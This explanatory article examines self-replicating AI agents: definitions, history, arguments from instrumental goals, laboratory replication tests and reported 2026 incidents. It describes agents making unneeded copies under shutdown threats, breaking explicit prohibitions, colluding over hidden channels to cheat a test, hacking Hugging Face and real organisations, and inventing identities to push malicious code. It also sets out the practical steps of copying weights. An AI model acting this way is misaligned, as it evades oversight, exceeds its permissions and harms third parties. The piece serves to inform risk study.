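# Self-propagating AI: how it could spread and why some policymakers urge caution

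## What self-propagating AI is

Self-propagating AI is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other computers, where the copies go on to make more copies, without a human's help. Computer worms have spread between machines for decades. A newer possibility is that a capable AI model, able to write software and work around obstacles, could spread too. Models have already copied themselves in laboratory tests, and governments have named the risk. Self-propagation is a concern because it makes a program harder to shut down. People can switch off a program that runs in one place, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that once it runs in many places and each copy can start others, somebody has to disable every copy.

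### What a working copy needs

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Some of the models examined in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) have about 14 billion weights and can run on a personal computer. At the common size of two bytes per weight, such a file takes up about 28 gigabytes.

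The file does nothing until a computer loads the weights into memory and carries out an enormous number of calculations for each fragment of text. This process, called inference, needs its own software and plenty of memory and processing power, which for large models usually means specialised graphics processors.

Inference produces only text (or, in some models, images and sound). To let a model take actions, developers put it inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness that Pan and colleagues built runs in a loop. The model writes a plan and a next step, the harness executes that step as a command on the computer, and the result goes back to the model as text, until the model writes that the task is finished. A model and a harness together make an agent. A model alone normally cannot read its own weights, but Hintze (2026) explains in *Self-Replicating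 Language Models* that an agent with access to the file system could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance.

To host a working copy, a machine needs the weights, the inference software, the harness and hardware strong enough for the model, and all of it has to be running. Pan and colleagues' working definition of self-replication also requires the copy to have the same functions as the original and to be separate from it, so that the copy keeps running if the original stops. They count an attempt as a success only when both the model and the harness are running on the new device and respond to requests.

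The requirement that a copy be separate from the original rules out many of the best-known models. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. An agent built on a closed model can copy its harness to another computer, but the copy will still send every request to the developer's server, and if the developer turns that server off, both the original and the copy stop. For this reason, Pan and colleagues worked mainly with open-weight models. Air and colleagues also included closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but had them install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of their own. This is decent evidence of the closed models' skill, but it shows one AI system installing another. To copy itself, a closed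 model would first have to obtain its own weights.

### Copying, replicating and improving

Writers on self-propagating AI tend to conflate several things. The most harmless is copying files. When an engineer backs up a model's weights, no new AI system starts running. In self-replication, the AI system itself creates a complete, working copy, with weights, a harness and running inference.

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) involves more than self-replication. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) used the term for the combined abilities to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to new challenges. A system that can install itself on a computer researchers provide, but cannot obtain one on its own, can self-replicate but falls short of ARA.

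Published definitions of self-replication differ. Pan and colleagues define it as replication on a device the system can already access, while Air and colleagues include gaining access to the new machine. Two research teams can therefore both report that a model "self-replicates" when one has shown much less than the other. Readers comparing their success rates should first check what the researchers provided at the start.

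Self-propagation also differs from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Copying a system does not make it more capable. Hintze argues that a lineage that reproduces by copying its weight file does not evolve, because the copies are exact and selection has no variation to work on. A thousand copies can still do more work than one, so the number of copies matters even when their capability stays the same.

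Copying alone shouldn't worry anybody. For example, a company that runs a chatbot may use software that launches forty more copies when requests build up on a busy morning, loading the same weights onto forty more machines, and shuts them down in the evening. Nobody approves each copy, or needs to, because people at the company chose the machines in advance, set an upper limit, pay the bill and can stop all the copies.

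Now suppose the chatbot is an agent and starts a forty-first copy on a machine nobody assigned to it. The files are the same and the steps are nearly the same, but this copy has no limit, is missing from the company's list, and the switch that stops the other forty does not work on it. Any further copies it starts will be missing from the list too. When people approve copies, even once and in general terms, somebody knows what is running and can stop it.

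Some cases fall between these two. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as the deployment of a complete, functional replica onto other machines "without human supervision", and one of its tests resembles the chatbot company's ordinary business. The researchers ask an agent to keep a service balanced as demand changes, and check whether it replicates itself while doing so. In a newer scenario, an automatic process keeps scaling the service down to reclaim resources. In such a setting, a person has approved the goal but not the particular copy. Whether the agent has overstepped depends on limits that the operator may never have written down.

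### Capability and propensity

The phrase "without human help" is ambiguous because it can describe a system that was told to replicate itself or one that started on its own. In the main experiment of Pan and colleagues, the researchers told each system to replicate itself and then left it alone. This kind of experiment measures capability, which is whether a system can do something if it tries. It does not measure propensity, which is whether the system tends to try. To study propensity, researchers have to set some other task and watch whether the system starts copying itself without being told to.

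Air and colleagues measure capability, so they leave refusals out of their success rates. The largest open-weight model in their study refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, and they calculated its success rate from the other 47. This is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, but the resulting percentage is not the chance that the model would spread if someone left it running.

An AI model can spread on its own initiative only if it tries to copy itself and is capable enough to succeed. But a person can deliberately release an AI worm, which is malicious software that spreads between computers and uses an AI model to decide how. That person supplies the aim, so the model only needs to be skilled enough and not refuse.

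### From von Neumann to Asilomar

The theory of self-reproducing machines is older than any software that could put it into practice. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published as a book in 1966, the mathematician John von Neumann discussed a puzzle about machines that build machines. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, but a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. This suggests that a machine can only build something simpler than itself, so a line of machines building machines would eventually end.

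His answer was a design in three parts. A constructor, A, builds any machine X when it receives a description of X, written φ(X). A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, runs the other two in order: it has B make two copies of φ(X), has A build X while using up one of them, then attaches the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose. Von Neumann then let X be the machine A + B + C itself. Given its own description, the machine produces

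(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

which is a second machine with a description attached, ready to begin again. (The book's editor adds that B must make one extra copy if the parent is to keep a description of its own.) The trick lies in using the description twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as plain material to duplicate. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, credits this double use with avoiding an infinite regress, in which every description would have to contain a description of itself.

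Von Neumann stressed that none of the three parts can reproduce alone, and the same is true of the parts of an AI agent. Weights on a disk do nothing on their own, and a harness without a model has nothing to direct it. Like φ, the weights have two roles, since the agent first copies them as a file and the inference software then runs them. The parallel is loose because an agent relies on computers it did not build, though Hintze replies that no organism builds everything it depends on either.

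Hintze also tested the older scheme with tiny language models of up to about 1.2 million weights. Each model had learned to write out one short program that, when run, trained a new model to write out the same program. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring sampled were exact copies. The others contained errors, all of them fatal. When Hintze padded the program with comments that the computer ignores, a harmless error survived, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. Von Neumann had predicted that a random change would most probably be lethal, but that some changes would be harmless and heritable. He also surmised that above a critical level of complexity the building of machines by machines could become "explosive", with each machine able to produce others more complex than itself. This is nearer to recursive self-improvement than to a growing number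 of identical copies. Hintze finds that reproduction by teaching a successor is technically and economically out of reach for today's large models for now, which leaves copying the file as the practical route.

The first major attack by code that spread itself across a network came in 1988, and the code had no intelligence. On 2 November, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental program from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the program reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers then on the internet within hours, and most sites had removed it after two days. The report distinguishes worms, which spread on their own, from viruses in the narrow sense, which need a person to pass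 them on, usually unknowingly.

Morris seems to have lost control of his program almost at once. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the affected sites, he saw that it was copying itself and reinfecting machines faster than he had expected, and he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it. But the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message got through too late. It destroyed no files, but the disruption cost an estimated several million dollars, and Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

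The Morris worm had no goals or understanding; self-copying code and one misjudgement about speed were enough to cause the disruption. It relied on a few fixed weaknesses and could not devise a new approach once experts had repaired them, whereas an AI worm might. But an AI worm that carries its own model has to move gigabytes of weights and find hardware that can run them. Hintze expects the size of current large models to make covert spread easy to detect, but acknowledges that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

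By 2017, discussions of how to govern AI included self-replication. That January, researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met in Asilomar, California, at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The conference produced the 23 principles in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could lead to a rapid increase in quality or quantity.

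The text of the principles does not include a claim that these two abilities are enough for AI to outsmart humanity one day, although Pan and colleagues describe the principles as a warning of this. The text also does not set a red line, meaning a rule that forbids a capability, behaviour or use outright. It covers only systems *designed* to replicate, so it does not address an agent that copies itself in pursuit of some other task.

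California's legislature endorsed the principles through Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which passed the Assembly on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215*, a legislative tracking page. The resolution, California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reprints all 23 principles, including number 22, and "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI development and policy. It created no duties, and Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a celebratory announcement, acknowledges that the principles establish no enforceable policies or regulations. Because lawmakers voted on all the principles at once, the vote is weak evidence of what they thought about self-replication in particular.

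### The steps from a copy to a danger

A single unapproved copy of an AI system would become a danger to humanity only after several steps, each of which could fail. Something has to start the system spreading, either a person's instruction or the system's own pursuit of a goal. The system must then set up a working copy and reach machines that nobody gave it access to. The copies have to multiply faster than people find and remove them, and withstand attempts to shut them down. The result would be a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no easy way of regaining it.

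Even then, the copies would have to do harm on a vast scale. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. They reserve "existential" for outcomes that permanently prevent humanity from recovering its full potential, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment.

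## What could set an AI system spreading

A person might deliberately release an AI system that spreads. A system might also copy itself because extra copies help with a task somebody gave it, or because it has aims of its own and has to keep running to pursue them. Deliberate release has plenty of precedent, and some experimental evidence since 2025 shows agents copying themselves to finish a task. The case that a system might seek survival for its own ends still rests mostly on argument.

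### Deliberate release

People might release a spreading AI system without wanting a catastrophe. A criminal might want a worm that earns money, a government might want to disrupt an enemy's networks, and a student might misjudge an experiment, as Morris did in 1988. Some people would do it for the spectacle. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT, built on OpenAI's models, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It ran some web searches and posted on Twitter. The episode was closer to a stunt than a threat, but it is evidence that someone would try to release a dangerous system.

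Such people are limited mostly by the models, some of which lack the skill and some of which refuse. The developer of a closed model can also watch how customers use it and cut them off. These protections are weaker for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls its instructions and any further training, and the developer cannot recall the file. The danger from such people therefore depends a lot on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. OpenAI described how its own agents broke into another company's systems in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and says others may then use them deliberately for attacks.

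### The argument from instrumental goals

The standard explanation of why an AI system might copy itself without being asked comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Omohundro's opening example is a robot that plays chess. He argues that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and make copies of itself. Its only goal is to win at chess, not to survive, but it cannot win while it is off, and more computers would help it play better.

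Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The system has a goal, and it chooses actions by how much they help to reach that goal.
2. For almost any goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it, or a copy with the same goal, keeps running and has more computing power.
3. The system can work this out and has the means to act on it.
4. Nothing else in its goals or training weighs heavily enough against copying itself.

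If all four hold, the system will copy itself, even though survival was never one of its final goals. Philosophers call survival an instrumental goal in this case, because the system pursues it only as a means to something else. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. Systems with very different final goals would converge on the same few means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily have kinder aims. And he noted that a program able to duplicate itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something else keeps pursuing the same goal.

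The second premise is weaker when a shutdown is unlikely. Suppose there is a probability *q* that someone shuts a system down before it finishes its task, and that it is otherwise certain to succeed. Alone, it succeeds with probability 1 − *q*. With one backup copy, which people find and shut down independently of the first, it succeeds with probability 1 − *q*². The backup therefore adds *q*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 1%, the backup adds just under one percentage point, which a slight delay or a slight risk of discovery would outweigh. If *q* is 50%, it adds 25 points. By this argument, a system has little reason to make backups during a short task that nobody is likely to interrupt, and much more reason when the task is long and it expects interference.

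The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the convergence claim more formally in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by asking what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, keep its options open and leave less to chance. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. The result undercuts the claim that convergence follows from rationality alone, but it leaves open what trained systems will do, because nobody trains AI systems to have random desires.

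Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed the neural networks behind today's AI, rejects this worry entirely. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. They say that humans got this drive from evolution, and that AI, which did not evolve in this way, has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in.

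This argument works well against the robots in films, but not against Omohundro's chess robot, which has no survival instinct. In a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a bare objective without safeguards.

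That reply is really an attack on the fourth premise, and I think it is where the two sides actually disagree.

Both can accept that a badly specified system might resist shutdown. They disagree about how reliably designers can train against that tendency, and whether the first failures will be mild enough to learn from. The first premise fits language models only loosely, because they do not maximise one explicit goal as the chess robot does. But they learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive, so a model could pick up something like a survival drive without anyone building it in.

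### Copying under pressure

The most extensive experiments on whether agents copy themselves without being asked come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The results appear in the July 2025 and February 2026 editions of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* and in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). All three publications draw on the same set of experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

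Each agent ran as an online service on a group of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts, stops and counts copies of services. In the load test, the balancing task mentioned earlier, the researchers told the agent to take "appropriate measures" if its queue of requests or its response times worsened, and did not mention copying. In the threat test, they told it to keep its service continuously available while an automatic process kept removing copies. They tested 18 models, three of them both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, and ran ten trials per test for each of the resulting 21 versions.

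In both tests, 18 of the 21 versions copied themselves at least once. This was expected, because the researchers counted the load test as complete only when the agent had at least three copies running. A more telling measure is how often an agent made more copies than the task needed. The table shows the number of trials out of ten in which this happened for some of the models.

| Model | Load: copied itself | Load: too many copies | Threat: copied itself | Threat: too many copies |
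|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no extended reasoning) | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, but that share depends on how often an agent must make too many copies to be counted. In the load test, 14 of the 21 versions made too many at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. In the threat test, the figures were 11 and eight. The threat figures also seem to omit some copies. In one trial recorded in the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Qwen-2.5-72b repeatedly asked for nine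 copies, yet it is listed as having no trials with too many copies.

The setup encouraged copying quite strongly, since the agents had an operations manual, permission to start copies and no stated limit on how many. In the threat test, the only lasting solution was to start a new, separate group of copies that the automatic process would not touch. The researchers describe this as escape under survival pressure, but the instructions told the agent to keep the service alive, and a human engineer with the same instructions might well have done the same. Some of the excess copying looks more like poor bookkeeping than self-preservation. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started a new group, saw that the old one was still shrinking, and started another.

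Agents built on closed models also copied only their harness, not the weights. The tests do show that many agents will overshoot when nobody sets a limit, and that some will work around a process that is reclaiming resources for other users.

In a variation on the load test, the researchers told four of the versions not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources, while still requiring them to fix the overload. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini copied itself in two trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32b, without its reasoning mode, still copied itself in nine trials. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped replicating entirely, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in all ten trials, though never more than the task required. The researchers deliberately made the demands conflict, but two of the four versions still usually broke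 an explicit prohibition to finish the task. A system might spread this way as a side effect of its work.

The researchers then added a threat that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. With this threat, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and made too many copies in two trials instead of none. Zhang and colleagues see a tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. A difference of one or two trials is weak evidence for this, especially as none of the other three versions copied itself more often under the threat. Reassuring results also need caution, because a model that made too many copies a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of not doing so in any of ten trials. The models are also old. The February 2026 edition tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for other risks, but its replication results cover only models available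 by July 2025.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went much further than those in the Shanghai experiments, and did so on real systems. The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

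METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, sent three people to investigate. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

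The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

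Much of this fits the argument from instrumental goals, because the agents sought access, credentials and computing power as means to a narrow goal. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. Their behavior fits self-preservation much less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own runs, because the results would help others to cheat. The agent that started the main channel handed its research to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. Bostrom's remark about programs that can duplicate themselves describes this better than a survival instinct does, because individual runs were expendable and the work carried on.

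The incident is also evidence on the fourth premise. Of 533 agents already active on the channel when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some agents declined, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Training had evidently given the agents some resistance to joining the attack, but too little to stop most of them.

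The agents ran under unusually permissive conditions, though, with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the inquiry, roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released. In a later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. That figure comes from the company whose safeguards failed, but it suggests that the software around a model makes a large difference to how it behaves.

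OpenAI's account does not explicitly rule out that an agent copied its own weights, but its list of what the agents reached and took includes no model's weights. The outside inquiry cannot settle the matter, because its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security breach. The agents on the channel came from test runs that OpenAI had launched, and they recruited one another by passing on methods, requests and goals. This is not self-replication, but it let a project grow from one agent to hundreds without anyone copying a model. A company that already runs thousands of agents has many that could be recruited in this way.

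The incidents at Anthropic were smaller. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were doing a hacking exercise and had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside testing firm had connected them by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model realised that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Most runs presumably never offered the opportunity, so these figures don't show how often Claude would do this if it could.

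The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in late July. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*.

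In the British case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Help Net Security reports that later agents found and used them, so the project again continued after the run that began it had ended. Neither the Anthropic case nor the British one, as reported, involved an agent copying its own weights.

METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

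### Survival for ends of its own

A system could also try to survive in order to pursue goals that nobody gave it. Developers train a model by rewarding certain behaviour, and it may acquire goals that differ from the ones they intended. If such a goal lasted beyond any single task, the argument from instrumental goals would apply more strongly. The system could be shut down at any point while it ran, whereas an agent with an hour's work may well finish before anyone interferes. The system would also have a reason to hide its goal, so a clean test result would be weaker evidence that it had no such goal.

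There is little sign so far of AI systems spreading because of an aim that nobody assigned them. In the Shanghai threat test, researchers assigned the goal of staying available, and the agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute were all working on, or cheating at, tests that people had set them. The closest case was the loyalty that some of OpenAI's agents showed to their "collective", which drew them away from their own tasks, but it still depended on runs that OpenAI had started. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after a large share of those runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

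In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a system is copying itself to complete a task or to pursue an aim of its own. An agent that copies itself to finish a job has no use for the copies afterwards, although the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that they can persist indefinitely if nobody arranges for their removal. But some jobs have no end, such as keeping a service available. If each copy carries that instruction, it has a reason to resist removal for as long as it runs. The people trying to shut the copies down would see behaviour much like that of a system that wanted to survive.

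## Setting up a working copy

If an agent trying to copy itself already has access to a second machine with suitable hardware, the remaining work is fairly ordinary system administration. The agent has to find its own files, move them, install the software needed for inference, start the model and the harness, and check that the copy responds. The agents that researchers tested in 2023 could not do this. By the end of 2024 some could, at least in a laboratory, although the researchers had made parts of the job easy and people still argue about how much the result proves.

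### Where attempts fail

An agent does not automatically know where its weights are, so it has to search the file system for them. Air and colleagues saw the largest drop in success at this step. In their tests, one agent had to break into the target machine and then hand over to a second agent, which did the copying. In the 47 runs in which their largest open-weight model did not refuse, it gained full control of the target about 30 times. The second agent found the model files in about 12 of those runs, and nine ended with a copy that answered. The handover probably explains some of the loss, because the second agent started without the first one's memory, and some versions of its instructions gave less detail than others about what to copy.

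Moving the files mostly just takes time. A model with 72 billion weights is about 145 gigabytes, which takes around 20 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. But the target's disk may be too small. When Pan and colleagues deliberately left too little space, their agent deleted files already on the target. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested, most often Claude Opus 4.6, skipped the transfer. Without being told to, they worked out that the same weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, expects a transfer of 100 gigabytes through a company's network to be very conspicuous. A download from a public site would be just as large, but it would not show up as a huge file leaving the original machine.

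Next, the agent has to install the software the copy needs. Pan and colleagues deliberately left some of the necessary packages off the list in the agent's folder, so the agent had to notice what was missing and install it. The agent then has to start two programs, one that runs the model and one that runs the harness, and make sure the new harness sends its requests to the new model. If the harness still sends them to the original model, the copy will seem to work until the original stops.

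Agents have failed at this stage in some odd ways. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes trials in which an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B did not realise that its copy needed a running model. It either kept trying to work out why the copy did not respond or started a dummy program in place of the model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that its own model was blocking a connection the copy needed, so it shut the model down, which ended the attempt.

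An agent can mistake a dummy for a copy, so researchers have to check for themselves. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 study, a person sent each copy a greeting and waited for a reply. Tests without such a check measure something much easier. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models five tasks, such as copying the agent's code into another container (an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer) or starting a background process. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. But none of them moved any weights, and by default the containers had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a capable model.

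### Testing the skills one by one

Early tests did not require agents to make a complete copy of themselves. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR (then ARC Evals) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. They gave each agent 12 tasks they considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in the real world. When a model refused, a person overrode the refusal, because the aim was to measure ability. The agents completed only nine of the 48 runs, all on four simple tasks, such as finding a password in a file system or making a phone call through an online service.

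The task closest to self-copying was to install GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented server. All four agents failed, although they had an account with the cloud provider. One rented a large server and downloaded some relevant code, which counted as partial success. Another never considered renting a smaller server, a third delegated the work badly, and the fourth did not save the key file. In a separate task, the Claude agent tried to make its harness restart automatically, but issued a command that would have killed the harness if the real one had been running on that machine.

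Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but warned that their tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. That was sensible, because the agents failed largely because of poor debugging, repetitive loops and confusion about their own situation, and better models or harnesses could plausibly fix all three.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a larger set of tests. AISI's *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four domains:

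- obtaining weights, which means getting them out of a controlled environment
- obtaining resources, either computing power or the money to pay for it
- replicating onto compute, which means deploying a copy on new machines
- persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control

Only the third of the four domains is about setting up a working copy. The four domains contain 20 families of tasks, which AISI tried on seven models. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a "pass@10" score above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models were good at jobs with a clear interface, such as renting a server of the right size. They failed completely at the identity check that financial services use for new customers, and they struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch. Some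 claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing.

A pass@10 score is normally the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

This score passes 50% once *p* reaches about 6.7%, so a model can fail a task 93 times in 100 and still score above 50%. The measure is useful for judging whether a model can ever do something dangerous, since a real system might get many tries. It gives much less information about how reliably the model does it.

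Passing the tasks separately also doesn't show that a model could do them all in sequence. Suppose replication takes four independent stages and a model succeeds at each 7% of the time. Its chance of passing all four on the first try is 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 40,000. If it can try each stage ten times, its chance rises to about 7%. Whether it would get those extra tries depends on the consequences of a failure. An agent can restart a failed download, but a failed attempt to get weights past a developer's defences might alert somebody.

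Separate tasks also begin from a state that the researchers have prepared, whereas in a real sequence the agent has to work with what it left at the previous stage, so early success is a poor guide to whether it will finish. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that in the Shanghai threat test, most of the 21 versions completed the first two milestones every time, but few regularly finished the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished it in 70% of its trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%.

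AISI accepts that success on every RepliBench component would not guarantee replication, but argues that a model that cannot do all of them probably cannot replicate autonomously. This holds for the full scenario, in which a system has to escape, pay its own costs and stay hidden, but not for copying alone. An agent that already has its weights and a suitable machine needs no money or bank account, so it could fail much of RepliBench and still copy itself.

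AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at deploying copies and keeping access to them, and AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

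These figures are more than a year old, and models have since become much better at copying. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy of the Qwen model in 6% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 81%. Air and colleagues report that all their models broke into the target at high rates, so most of this improvement was probably in the steps after the break-in.

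### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process at once. They built one agent on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and another on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, then told each to start a copy of itself on the machine it was already running on, without explaining how. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine, and neither ever refused.

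The original and the copy shared a machine, so the weights did not have to travel over a network. The researchers had also seen a copy succeed between two networked computers, using compressed versions of the models, but the published success rates come from the single machine. Those rates are also rough because each is based on only ten trials. Five successes are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 81%, and nine with anything above about 55%. In a further test, the one that came closest to self-propagation, the researchers told each agent to pass the instruction on so that its copy would make another copy. Both models managed this at least once, but the researchers unfortunately give no success rate.

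The March 2025 study was larger and set a harder task. It tested 32 agents, each built on a different open-weight model, and the copy had to run in a separate container, although both containers were on the same physical server. Each agent received login details and had to use them to obtain the new container. It then had to move its files, install what was missing and start everything within two hours, or 40 minutes for the smaller models.

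Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials, so the count could include agents that failed nine times. The strongest agents, built on Qwen-2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Large, a French model, each succeeded in 70% of trials. One built on the much smaller Qwen-2.5-14B succeeded in 30%. Some of the 21 agents that never succeeded may also be capable, because an agent with a low success rate could easily fail all ten trials.

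Success rates rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.69 between them and scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models. No agent succeeded if its model scored below about 39. Pan and colleagues did not train any of the models to replicate, so the skill seems to come with being good at writing code and following instructions. This makes it hard to remove. In their 2024 study, they considered removing material about language models and harnesses from the training data, but acknowledged that this would unavoidably make models worse at coding.

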